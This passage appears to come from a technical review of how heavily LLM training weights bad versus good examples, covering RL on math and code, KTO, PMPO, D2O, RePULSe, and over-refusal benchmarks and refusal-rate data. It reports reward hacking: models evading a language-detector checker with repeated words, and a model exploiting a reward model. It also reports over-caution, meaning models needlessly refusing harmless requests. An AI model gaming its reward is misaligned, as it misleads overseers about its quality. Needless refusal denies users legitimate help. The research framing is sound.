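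This is closer to Zhu and colleagues' setting than the numbers 2 and 10 suggest. DAPO normalizes rewards so that the two sides start with roughly equal totals, so doubling one side gives a ratio of about 1:2. Weighted REINFORCE gives the same ratio when the model gets five in six solutions right. Tang and colleagues also ran weighted REINFORCE on all three models. It averaged 0.8 to 1.2 points more than DAPO across five benchmarks, but they picked each method's best checkpoint using those same benchmarks.

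The two teams disagree mainly about training on bad examples alone. Several differences between their experiments could explain this, and the base model is probably the most important. Training on bad examples alone helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B in both teams' experiments. Tang and colleagues object that its Pass@32 was only comparable to DAPO's, but Zhu and colleagues' bad-only model also led GRPO by just 1.8 points, or about half a problem, at 32 attempts on AIME 2025. The teams also emphasized different measures. Zhu and colleagues focused on success over many attempts, where varied solutions help, while Tang and colleagues' main benchmark results are average accuracy. Finally, Tang and colleagues made 16 updates on each batch of solutions, compared with Zhu and colleagues' 4, so by the last few updates the model was learning from mistakes it might no longer make.

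All four base models in the two studies are Qwen models or, in DeepSeek's case, derived from one. This is a real limitation because Qwen models are unusually easy to improve. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that they benefit even from rewards unrelated to correctness.

### Fast gains that don't last

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, ran larger experiments on 25,000 competitive programming problems, with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. They began with equal total weights for right and wrong programs, then changed the weight on the wrong ones.

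Giving extra weight to incorrect programs produced fast early gains, but the reward later fell and ordinary GRPO caught up. Pass@100 also dropped, which counts against the claim that penalties preserve variety. Giving extra weight to correct programs quickly made the model's output less varied.

Decugis and colleagues attribute the first problem to the variety of failures. Correct programs look alike, so their updates point in similar directions, but wrong programs fail in many unrelated ways, so the updates away from them largely cancel. The one shared direction that remains amounts to "write fewer tokens that aren't code". In the 7-billion-parameter model, up to 90% of the change ended up in the output layer. The model learned this lesson quickly and then had trouble learning anything else.

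Researchers disagree about when in training to give bad examples extra weight. Decugis and colleagues recommend balancing successes and failures early on and giving failures more weight later. They would favor successes only while the model rarely succeeds. Zhu and colleagues suggest the opposite order, possibly with a warm-up on bad examples alone. Tang and colleagues also add extra weight at the start and then phase it out. Their method doubles the weight of the least likely tokens in right answers and the most likely tokens in wrong ones. Removing either half lowered scores on three math benchmarks by the same 2.4 points, so the choice of tokens seems to have mattered in both right and wrong answers.

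*GRAIL* (2026) found less symmetry between right and wrong answers. It gives more weight to the tokens that seem to matter most for the outcome, and it reached its highest accuracy when it did this only in wrong answers. The proposed explanation is that an error often involves only a few tokens, while a correct solution depends on many steps. This is a reason to target penalties carefully, but not necessarily to make them larger.

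### Checkers that can only reject

Many checks can prove an answer wrong but not right. Programming problems, for example, usually come with a few public tests. A program that fails one is wrong, but a program that passes them all may still have a bug. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that on TACO, a collection of programming problems, 64.5% of the Qwen3-4B programs that passed the public tests were wrong. Rewarding every program that passes would therefore reinforce many incorrect ones.

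Their method penalizes rejected answers and never directly rewards accepted ones. It uses the fading penalty that Zhang and colleagues designed for unlearning, multiplied by the share of the model's 16 attempts at the problem that the checker accepted. If the checker rejects all 16, the method skips the problem, because there is no indication of where the probability taken from the rejected answers should go. Accepted answers therefore still affect training, by showing that the model can produce something better.

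Here is how Qwen3-4B did on CodeContests, another set of programming problems:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| Weighted REINFORCE | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 |
| Penalties only, with the two brakes | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

With 512 attempts, both methods that rely heavily on bad examples are far ahead, and they solve many problems that the base model never solves. With one attempt, GRPO is ahead by more than ten points, and weighted REINFORCE does worse than the base model. The methods that rely on bad examples are therefore better for a programmer who can run hundreds of candidates through a full set of tests. Although GRPO's rewards are unreliable, it is the better choice for someone who asks a chatbot for one program.

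### Old mistakes and other models' mistakes

The balance between good and bad examples has a different effect when the answers are off-policy, meaning that an older version of the model or another model wrote them. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that a model has less to learn from off-policy failures, because it may never have been likely to make them.

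Their method subtracts a baseline $V$ from every reward. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, then $V=0$ means imitating the right answers and ignoring the wrong ones, and $V=1$ means ignoring the right answers and training the model away from the wrong ones. For a simplified model with a separate score for each answer, they prove that training improves on the model that wrote the data as long as $V$ is below the average reward. If $V$ is at or above the average, the trained model usually collapses onto very few answers, often just one, and can do worse than the model that wrote the data.

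If a share $p$ of the answers is right, the effective weights of right and wrong answers are $p(1-V)$ and $(1-p)V$. These are equal exactly at that threshold, $V = p$, so the theorem requires good examples to have more total weight than bad ones. A low baseline also worked better in experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, though in theory a very low one makes learning slow.

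The low baseline helps partly by keeping the model near its data. Suppose half the answers are right and the baseline $V$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The coefficient on right answers rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the one on wrong answers rises from −0.5 to −0.4. Adding 0.1 to both is the same as adding a little SFT on *all* the old answers, including the wrong ones. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) makes this point in general form.

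Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, also trained on stored answers but ended up with nearly the opposite balance. They multiply the penalty on a wrong answer by the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the data was generated, capped at 1. The penalty therefore shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, much as it does in the loss from Mao and colleagues. Right answers keep their full weight.

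They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on grade-school math. Without the brake, the penalties eventually made the model write mostly unusable text. With the brake, accuracy was highest when right answers had 10–20% of the effective weight, so that wrong ones initially counted four to nine times as much. Training on right answers alone was stable but gave substantially lower accuracy.

The two results are compatible, because heavy penalties on old mistakes seem to be dangerous only if they don't fade as the mistakes disappear. Le Roux and colleagues also found that changing the mix of examples worked slightly better than getting the same ratio by changing the coefficients, perhaps because the model learns more from a new mistake than from a repeated one. Keeping one right answer per problem and filling the rest of the data with wrong ones raised accuracy on grade-school math from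 75.4% with random sampling to 79.6%. It helped less in early rounds on the harder MATH problems, where right answers were scarce.

### Imitating wrong solutions

Even a wrong solution can serve as a good example. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) used SFT to train one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model to imitate 19,000 long solutions with correct final answers, and another to imitate 19,000 solutions to the same problems with incorrect final answers. On AIME 2024, the model trained on correct solutions scored 52.75%, the one trained on incorrect solutions scored 41.67%, and the standard chat version of the same model scored 10%.

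Long solutions contain a lot of useful reasoning even when the final answer is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a model adds up the multiples of 7 between 100 and 200. It correctly finds 14 numbers, from 105 to 196, but takes 105 + 196 to be 299 and gets a total of 2,093. It then rechecks the total by adding the numbers one by one and gets 2,107, which is right, but after more confused reasoning it answers 2,093. A checker marks the whole solution wrong, so ordinary training penalizes the decision to recheck and the correct result along with the addition error.

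Yang and colleagues had two other models judge each step of the wrong solutions, and halved the penalty on steps that both considered correct. In a model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, this raised the average over four benchmarks from 66.1 to 68.5, compared with 67.4 when every step got the full penalty. SFT on the model's own right answers lowered the average to 64.6. Giving those steps a moderate reward also beat the full penalty on the two AIME tests. *ResRL* (2026) also addresses the overlap between right and wrong answers, by limiting penalties to what the wrong ones don't share with the right ones.

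### From math problems to harm and honesty

These methods work best when the labels are reliable and the model can already produce good answers. In alignment, the labels are often unreliable. Xu and colleagues found that when Qwen3-4B checked its own solutions to olympiad problems, 95.8% of its rejections were justified, but it caught only 12.5% of the wrong solutions. A judge of harm may also reject many good answers, and if it does so consistently, a model can learn strange behavior. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker rejected every answer that it identified as English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while an OLMo model learned to insert repetitive words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Similarly, if a judge always marks down blunt corrections, a model might learn to make its corrections hard to notice.

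Some safety checks resemble the public tests for programs. If a check finds someone's private address in an answer, the model has failed, but passing the check is only weak evidence that the answer is safe. Penalizing failures without rewarding passes therefore looks more promising for these checks than for a general judgment of whether an answer is honest.

On the second condition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could solve 96.9% of MATH problems within 256 attempts before this training, so probability taken from its wrong answers could move to correct ones. That is less certain for sycophancy, since pretrained models already lean toward a user's mistaken guess. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* studied models rewarded for matching their own most common answer. In mathematics, their errors differed from problem to problem and mostly canceled out. The paper predicts that verified labels will matter most where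 the same error recurs across many prompts, as with widely shared misconceptions, and a habit of agreeing with users would be that kind of error.

Pass@k is also a poor measure of safety, because it counts a problem as solved if at least one of k answers is good, while a safe model must avoid giving even one dangerous answer. A model that answers acceptably 99% of the time has a Pass@256 of practically 100%, but the chance that all 256 answers are acceptable is under 8%. Zhu and colleagues tracked a measure closer to what safety requires, the share of training problems on which all eight solutions were correct. That share rose most with good examples alone and least with bad examples alone.

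## Experiments on preference tuning, where answers are judged

A program can check the answer to a math problem but not whether advice to a worried parent is tactful. A person or another model labels answers of that kind, and raters often disagree. A larger coefficient on bad examples then also increases the influence of negative judgments that most raters wouldn't share.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), from Ethayarajh and colleagues, has separate coefficients for good and bad examples, so a developer can change the balance between them directly.

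### How KTO works

KTO trains on single answers labeled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. Let $\rho(y)$ again be an answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss on one answer is

$$\begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log\rho(y)-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0-\log\rho(y))\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is bad.} \end{cases}$$

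The coefficient $\lambda_D$ applies to desirable answers and $\lambda_U$ to undesirable ones. The power function from prospect theory made training numerically unstable, so the S-shaped function $\sigma$ replaces it.

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the model in training and the reference model, which measures how far the model has drifted overall. As in prospect theory, gains are measured from the reference point, so an answer has gained only if its log-probability has risen by more than $z_0$. If a good answer's log-probability has risen by 5 and $z_0$ has also risen to 5, the loss on that answer is the same as at the start. A model therefore can't lower its loss on good answers through general drift alone.

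Measuring $z_0$ exactly would require sampling new answers throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each question in a batch with the answer to a different question, average the changes in log-probability, and set the result to zero if it is negative. This estimate is biased but quick to compute.

The push on an answer is strongest when $\log\rho(y)$ equals $z_0$ and weakens as $\log\rho(y)$ moves away from $z_0$ in either direction. Because $z_0$ can't be negative, good and bad examples can be pushed by different amounts even when their coefficients are equal. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, $z_0$ is 10, and a good answer's log-probability has risen by 5 while a bad answer's has fallen by 5. The good answer is then 5 below $z_0$ and the bad one 15 below, so the good answer is pushed about 1.6 times as hard.

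When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced $\sigma$ with a straight line, so that the push never faded, the model's score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 to 6.1.

### The coefficients set an approval threshold

When raters disagree about an answer, KTO pushes it both up and down. At the start of training, if a share $a$ of an answer's labels are good, the net push is proportional to

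$$a\,\lambda_D - (1-a)\,\lambda_U,$$

which is positive only if

$$a > \frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_D+\lambda_U}.$$

When KTO weights good and bad examples equally, it promotes answers that more than half of the raters approve of. If bad examples count double, the threshold rises to 67%, and if they count 20 times as much, it rises to 95%. Elkan's rule for refusing uses the same arithmetic. A 95% threshold would make little sense for jokes, but it could suit answers that might kill someone.

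A high threshold is especially harmful with preference data. Every pair produces one good label and one bad one, so an average answer loses half its comparisons even if nothing is wrong with it. When bad examples count double, KTO lowers the probability of every answer that wins less than two thirds of its comparisons.

### Changing the balance

Based on their experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good examples 1 to 1.5 times the effective weight of bad ones, except possibly when the goal is to prevent toxic text.

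They tested different weights on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT. They split the UltraFeedback pairs into single answers, made one pass through the data, and kept the coefficient on bad examples at 1. Since good and bad answers were equally common, the coefficient on good examples was also the ratio of good to bad in effective weight. HumanEval is a test of programming:

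| Coefficient on good examples | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 32.8 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

Equal weights did best on GSM8K and BBH. Doubling the relative weight of bad examples (the first row) lowered the BBH score by 22 points, while doubling the weight of good ones lowered the GSM8K score by 10. Programming scores varied little and followed no clear pattern.

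The table supports roughly equal weights better than it supports the recommended range. A coefficient of 1.33, well inside that range, scored 5 points lower on BBH than 0.75, which is outside it. The table has no error bars. It also includes no measure of harm, so it doesn't test the exception for toxic text.

Another of their experiments can look like evidence that bad examples are enough. They discarded 90% of the good examples and kept all the bad ones, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model still did better than one trained with DPO on the full set of pairs. But they also raised the coefficient on the remaining good examples to 13.33. The ratio of good to bad in effective weight was therefore

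$$(13.33 \times 0.1) : (1 \times 1) = 1.33 : 1,$$

so good examples still had more total weight. The result suggests that KTO can manage with few *different* good examples if each one counts heavily. To find out whether bad examples suffice, one would have to leave the coefficient at 1, which would give a ratio of 1:10.

### Subtracting bad answers from what the model already does

At Google DeepMind, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, did train on bad examples alone. Their method, PMPO, maximizes

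$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\log\pi_\theta(y)] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\log\pi_\theta(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The mixing parameter $\alpha$ divides the weight between good and bad examples. With $\alpha = 1$ the model learns only from good examples, and with $\alpha = 0$ only from bad ones.

The KL term here is the reverse of the usual one because it averages over answers from the *reference* model. Apart from a constant, it equals the SFT loss on those answers, weighted by $\beta$. Training on bad examples alone therefore means imitating all of the reference model's answers while lowering the probability of those that raters labeled bad.

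Suppose half of the reference model's answers are bad. With $\beta = 2$, imitation gives the good half and the bad half a total weight of 1 each, and the penalty exactly cancels the weight on the bad half. This leaves the reference model without its bad answers. If $\beta$ is below 1, the penalty outweighs all the imitation, and nothing keeps the model stable.

The experiments fit this account. In simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk, the researchers tried values of $\beta$ from 0 to 2. Learning from bad examples alone worked only with a value above 1, while learning from good ones alone worked about equally well with any value.

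The same calculation suggests that rare failures need a stronger anchor. If only 5% of the reference model's answers are bad, exact cancellation requires $\beta = 20$, so imitation gets 20 times the total weight of the penalty. Abdolmaleki and colleagues make the general point that fewer bad examples call for a higher $\beta$, although they use a single value for all questions.

Their most striking result comes from a robot that learned to stack objects from recordings of 140,000 earlier attempts. They trained a separate network to estimate how well each action would turn out, and used it to label the actions in the first 40,000 attempts good or bad. Imitation covered all 140,000. The table gives the average reward:

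| What the robot learned from | Reward |
|---|---|
| Imitating all attempts | 24 |
| Good examples only | 27 |
| Good examples and imitation | 26 |
| Bad examples and imitation | 77 |
| Good examples, bad examples and imitation | 93 |

Bad examples helped far more than good ones here because the recordings contained many failures, and the penalty trained the robot not to imitate them. The labeled portion included few good examples, which put the good-only robot at a disadvantage. The researchers say they built the dataset to produce a strong effect and expect a weaker one in more natural settings.

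The score of 77 also reflects learning from good examples, since the robot copied successful attempts whenever it imitated the full set. The setup resembles NU learning, in which a learner combines labeled bad examples with a large unlabeled collection. It should work best when that collection already contains plenty of good behavior.

### Learning speed and reward hacking

The language experiment with PMPO is closer to ordinary alignment. Abdolmaleki and colleagues started from Gemma 2B, a small pretrained model, and used about 500,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them. The researchers treated the top two as good and the bottom two as bad. Training on both kinds raised the reward faster than training on either kind alone.

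Training on both good and bad examples also led soonest to reward hacking, in which a model finds answers that score well without being good. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those of the original Gemma model. The model trained on both kinds of example won more often at first, but partway through training it learned a strange behavior that lowered its win rate. Fast learning helps only while the reward remains accurate, so a developer using both kinds may need to stop training earlier.

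The main comparisons in all these experiments used an $\alpha$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. They show that a mixture can beat either extreme, but not whether 0.3 or 0.7 would have been better than 0.5.

### Who writes the anchors?

The method that Duan and colleagues call Distributional Dispreference Optimization, or D2O, uses human labels only for bad answers. For each bad answer $y_l$, the model writes $K$ answers of its own, $y_1$ to $y_K$, as anchors. With the settings they used, the loss is

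$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\rho(y_i) - \log\rho(y_l)\Big]\Big).$$

This is the DPO loss with the average of the model's own answers in place of the chosen answer. Averaging 11 of these answers dilutes the effect of an occasional harmful one. The terms for the averaged answers and the rejected answer have equal coefficients, so bad examples get no extra weight.

Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety data. Reward models scored harmfulness (lower is better) and helpfulness (higher is better), and GPT-4 compared the answers with those of the original Alpaca. Ties don't count as wins:

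| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Wins over Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | |
| SFT on human-labeled good answers | −0.35 | −12.18 | 35.1% |
| Plain penalty on bad answers | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| DPO on human-labeled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
| D2O without anchors | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| D2O with anchors written without instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |

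D2O reduced harmfulness by far the most, though the model also became less helpful. The version without anchors uses the same fading penalty that Zhang and colleagues designed for unlearning, and it did slightly worse than DPO on harmfulness.

D2O normally adds instructions to the prompts when the model writes anchors, including some that tell it to behave morally. The last row shows the results without those instructions. Nearly all the improvement disappeared, and the results were worse than with no anchors at all. The normal anchors therefore seem to be good examples, even though nobody labeled them, because the researchers chose instructions that made them better than the model's usual answers.

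Duan and colleagues also conclude, partly from two DPO runs, that human labels for bad answers matter more than human labels for good ones. The run that combined human-labeled bad answers with the model's own anchors had a harmfulness score of −2.97 (lower is better), compared with −0.73 for the run on pairs labeled by GPT-3.5. But the first run used about 168,000 responses and the second about 28,000, so the extra data could explain the better score.

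A further test on Phi-3-mini, another small model, used GPT-4o to select better anchors. The harmfulness score hardly changed (−15.13 to −15.35), but the helpfulness score rose from −2.16 to 0.78. This fits Cheng's proposed division of labor between prohibitions and preferences.

### When pushing down helps

Bad examples seem to help most when the best answers are ones the model rarely gives. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, compared methods that only raise the probability of good answers with methods that also use a negative gradient to lower the probability of bad ones. They began with an artificial problem in which each answer was ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and they could choose which answers were best. They then tested language models on invented goals, with rewards that depended only on an answer's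 length.

In one of these tasks, the best answer was the shortest possible. In another, it was about 203 tokens long, the average length in the data. Tajwar and colleagues found that a negative gradient matters most when the highest rewards go to unlikely answers, as in the first task. They advise that imitating good examples can be enough when the best answers are already common, as in the second.

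A model that learns from bad answers as well as good ones can overshoot the good ones. Suppose a model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 300 tokens, and a developer collects pairs and labels the shorter answer good. The shorter answer in each pair has an average length of 100 tokens, so a model that imitates the good answers perfectly will also average 100. A model that also learns to avoid the longer answers can keep shortening its answers toward zero. In the experiment by Geng and colleagues, the model's use of bold headings overshot in the same way.

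Continuing past the examples is useful when the goal lies further in the same direction. But human raters often favor longer answers, as Tajwar and colleagues note, and a model that keeps lengthening its answers can become tiresomely wordy.

In their experiments, learning from fresh on-policy answers brought a benefit on top of that from the negative gradient. It also helped most when the best answers were unlikely. On-policy training changes the model a little, samples new answers from it and repeats, so a good answer that was rare at the start can become common enough to reinforce.

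### Searching for rare bad answers

On-policy training has the opposite problem, because it seldom penalizes harmful answers that the model rarely writes. If a model writes a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, sampling one answer to each of 20,000 training prompts will produce about two. At the same rate, billions of conversations would produce hundreds of thousands.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second language model to find these answers. In their method, RePULSe, the second model learns to sample answer $y$ with a probability proportional to

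$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,e^{-b\,r(x,y)},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $b$ sets how strongly sampling favors low rewards. Because the main model's own probability is part of the formula, the search favors bad answers that the model might still write. Training then lowers their log-probability, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on the main model's own answers. As the main model changes, the second model keeps learning to find its remaining faults.

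This method raises the effective weight of bad examples by finding more of them. Zhao and colleagues compared it with a simpler approach that uses only the answers the main model happens to write, but adds a penalty that grows steeply as the reward falls. The simpler approach is much like putting a larger coefficient on the worst examples, and it can't penalize an answer the model never writes.

The first test of RePULSe used DistilGPT2, a very small model, and the single prompt "This man is a". Answers had at most two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the total probability of a list of offensive words exactly. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly but then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

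They then trained chat models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some written to provoke bad answers. They counted an answer as bad if its reward fell below a very low cutoff. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of bad answers than either standard reinforcement learning or the extra penalty. The gains were clearest where bad answers were rarest. RePULSe used half as many updates to the main model, because the other half of the samples went to the search. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack with adversarial text, though that test used only ten prompts for each model.

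RePULSe uses the plain penalty on log-probability because that penalty keeps working on rare answers. The search, the ordinary reinforcement learning and a strong KL penalty probably prevent the collapse that the log-probability penalty can cause. With a weaker KL penalty, models needed longer to train, and RePULSe fell well behind standard methods that had made twice as many passes through the data.

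The same reward model guided training and determined which answers counted as bad, so a harmful answer that it scored highly would go unnoticed in both steps. Large commercial models may also produce so few bad answers that the search has little to learn from. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a capable model trained to write the worst plausible answers would be dangerous if it leaked.

### What the 2026 comparisons add

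Most of these methods matched or outperformed DPO in their inventors' own experiments. KTO's advantage looked especially large in 2024, when it scored 53.5 on GSM8K, compared with 40.0 for DPO with the same starting model and data.

That advantage nearly vanished in a larger comparison. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters using DPO and 19 variants of it, five times each. The data and most other settings were the same throughout. Here are the GSM8K scores of some of the methods:

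| Method | Difference from DPO's loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Adds an SFT term and drops the reference model | 53.9 |
| DPOP | Penalizes a fall in the chosen answer's probability | 53.6 |
| IPO | Sets a target for the gap | 52.4 |
| KTO | Uses single answers | 50.5 |
| DPO | | 49.8 |
| SimPO | Divides by answer length and drops the reference model | 38.2 |

None of the 19 variants did significantly better than DPO after a correction for multiple comparisons, and SimPO did significantly worse. Li concludes that changes to the loss bring negligible gains.

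The data don't support such a strong conclusion. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across the five runs, so a variant would have needed a lead of roughly 6 points to pass the test. ORPO's 4-point lead didn't pass, although it could easily be real. Li writes that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, which can't be right. The two leading methods both do something extra to protect the chosen answers, which hints that this protection may help.

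KTO may also have been at a disadvantage because Li used the same learning rate for KTO and DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues say KTO usually works best with a rate two to ten times higher than DPO's.

The methods' ranking also depended on model size. In a separate comparison, SFT on the dataset's own solutions beat DPO by 54.4 to 49.1 at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, SFT scored 76.4, hardly better than the model's 75.8 before training. The methods that also use bad examples did better: KTO scored 80.2, DPO 83.9 and SimPO 85.8, although SimPO had scored the lowest of these three in the smaller model.

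This isn't good evidence that bad examples become more useful as models improve, because the two kinds of method learned from different good answers. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts. The scores also depend partly on whether the model presents its answer in the expected format, and Li estimates that poor formatting lowered the larger SFT model's measured accuracy by about 4 points.

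GSM8K has answers that a program can check, so Li's results may not carry over to tone or harm. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) tests MaPPO, an addition to the loss that takes account of reward scores, on three benchmarks where a model judges the answers. With a Qwen2.5 model of 7 billion parameters, MaPPO consistently improved DPO and four variants. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the same statistical correction as Li and still finds its new loss significantly better than DPO in all 21 comparisons. But both works test their own methods, and these gains could shrink in an independent comparison, as KTO's did.

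None of these 2026 comparisons varied the balance between good and bad examples within a single loss. The 2024 KTO sweep is still more direct evidence on that balance, though it used an older model and did not measure harm.

Equal coefficients also don't guarantee that chosen and rejected answers contribute equally. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model using a form of DPO with equal coefficients and an SFT term on the chosen answers. More than 96% of the growth in the gap between chosen and rejected answers came from the rejected ones becoming less likely.

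## Refusal rates and over-caution

Heavier penalties on harmful answers might also make a model refuse harmless requests. To test this, researchers have to measure both how often the model refuses requests it should answer and how often it answers requests it should refuse, and the KTO sweep measured neither.

### Counting needless refusals

Researchers in 2026 still use XSTest to measure over-refusal, often alongside a larger benchmark, OR-Bench. *Trust The Typical* (2026) describes OR-Bench as having about 80,000 harmless prompts that can trigger refusals, a hard subset of about 1,000, and a set of toxic prompts that a model should refuse.

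OR-Bench's classifier sorts responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts both kinds of refusal as errors. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a harm classifier would label a needless refusal as safe, because it contains nothing harmful. If a harm classifier supplies all the training labels, needless refusals are never used as bad examples.

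Combining the two errors in a single score means deciding how much each one matters. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process audio, takes the share $T$ of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share $O$ of harmless ones that it refuses, and computes

$$\frac{2\,T(1-O)}{T+(1-O)}.$$

A model that refuses 80% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones scores 0.80. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and 35% of harmless ones scores 0.78, although it answers only a twentieth as many harmful requests. The formula treats the two error rates symmetrically, which makes little sense if one error is 20 times as bad as the other.

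Across models, the two errors hardly vary together. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found a correlation of −0.03. These are some of the results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
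| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refused four in ten harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones, so a high refusal rate is no proof of safety. (The second column is less certain than the first, because the two judge models agreed closely about needless refusals but much less about unsafe answers.)

Each developer may still face a trade-off between the two errors. Some developers have better data or methods and do well on both, and these differences between developers can hide the trade-off.

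Measured refusal rates also depend on the test. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but only 4.22% of those in XSTest. Needless refusals can also affect some groups more than others. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts about Jewish people in one dataset, and Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish.

### Where models of 2026 stand

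Recent commercial models refuse very few requests that are clearly harmless. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results for single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. "API" refers to the model without any standing instructions, and "app" to the claude.ai website, which adds a system prompt containing safety instructions:

| Model | Needless refusals, API | Needless refusals, app | Harmless responses to harmful requests, API | Harmless responses to harmful requests, app |
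|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

Anthropic used its own prompts, so these figures aren't comparable with scores on OR-Bench.

The app made every model safer but also slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, harmless responses rose by 4.86 percentage points and needless refusals by 0.34. If harmful and harmless requests were equally common, the app would prevent about 14 harmful responses for each needless refusal it added. A system prompt works a little like the adjustable threshold that Elkan recommends for classifiers, because a developer can change it without retraining the model. OpenAI went further and trained a more cautious setting into GPT-6 Astra for users flagged as potentially high-risk.

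Anthropic found that, on cybersecurity tasks in its programming tool Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

The figures in the table leave out the separate safeguards that Anthropic runs around its models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards send questions on some topics to a weaker model. They trigger in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. Outside testers triggered them more often. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the weaker model answered about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, and that Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Fable 5.1's safeguards block much less defensive security work than Fable 5's did, but still more than Opus 5's.

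Much of the over-caution users see in these models may therefore come from the safeguards. Changing the weight on bad examples in the model's own training would not affect that part.

### Too many demonstrations of refusing

In the best-known early experiment on over-caution, Bianchi and colleagues added demonstrations of refusals to a training set of 20,000 ordinary instructions. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained without the demonstrations gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 demonstrations, or roughly 2% to 5% of the data, made the model much safer with no clear loss on general benchmarks. With 2,000 demonstrations, it was over-cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as questions about killing weeds or shooting a photo.

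The demonstrations generalized too far in one respect, but not far enough across different phrasings. When Bianchi and colleagues phrased the demonstrations as questions ("How do I break into a house?"), the model was less likely to refuse harmful requests phrased as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide").

Bad examples effectively had zero weight in training, so this isn't evidence against heavy penalties on bad answers. The model was trained on too many good examples of one kind, and probably too few helpful answers to dangerous-looking requests.

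### Refusing only the harmful part of a topic

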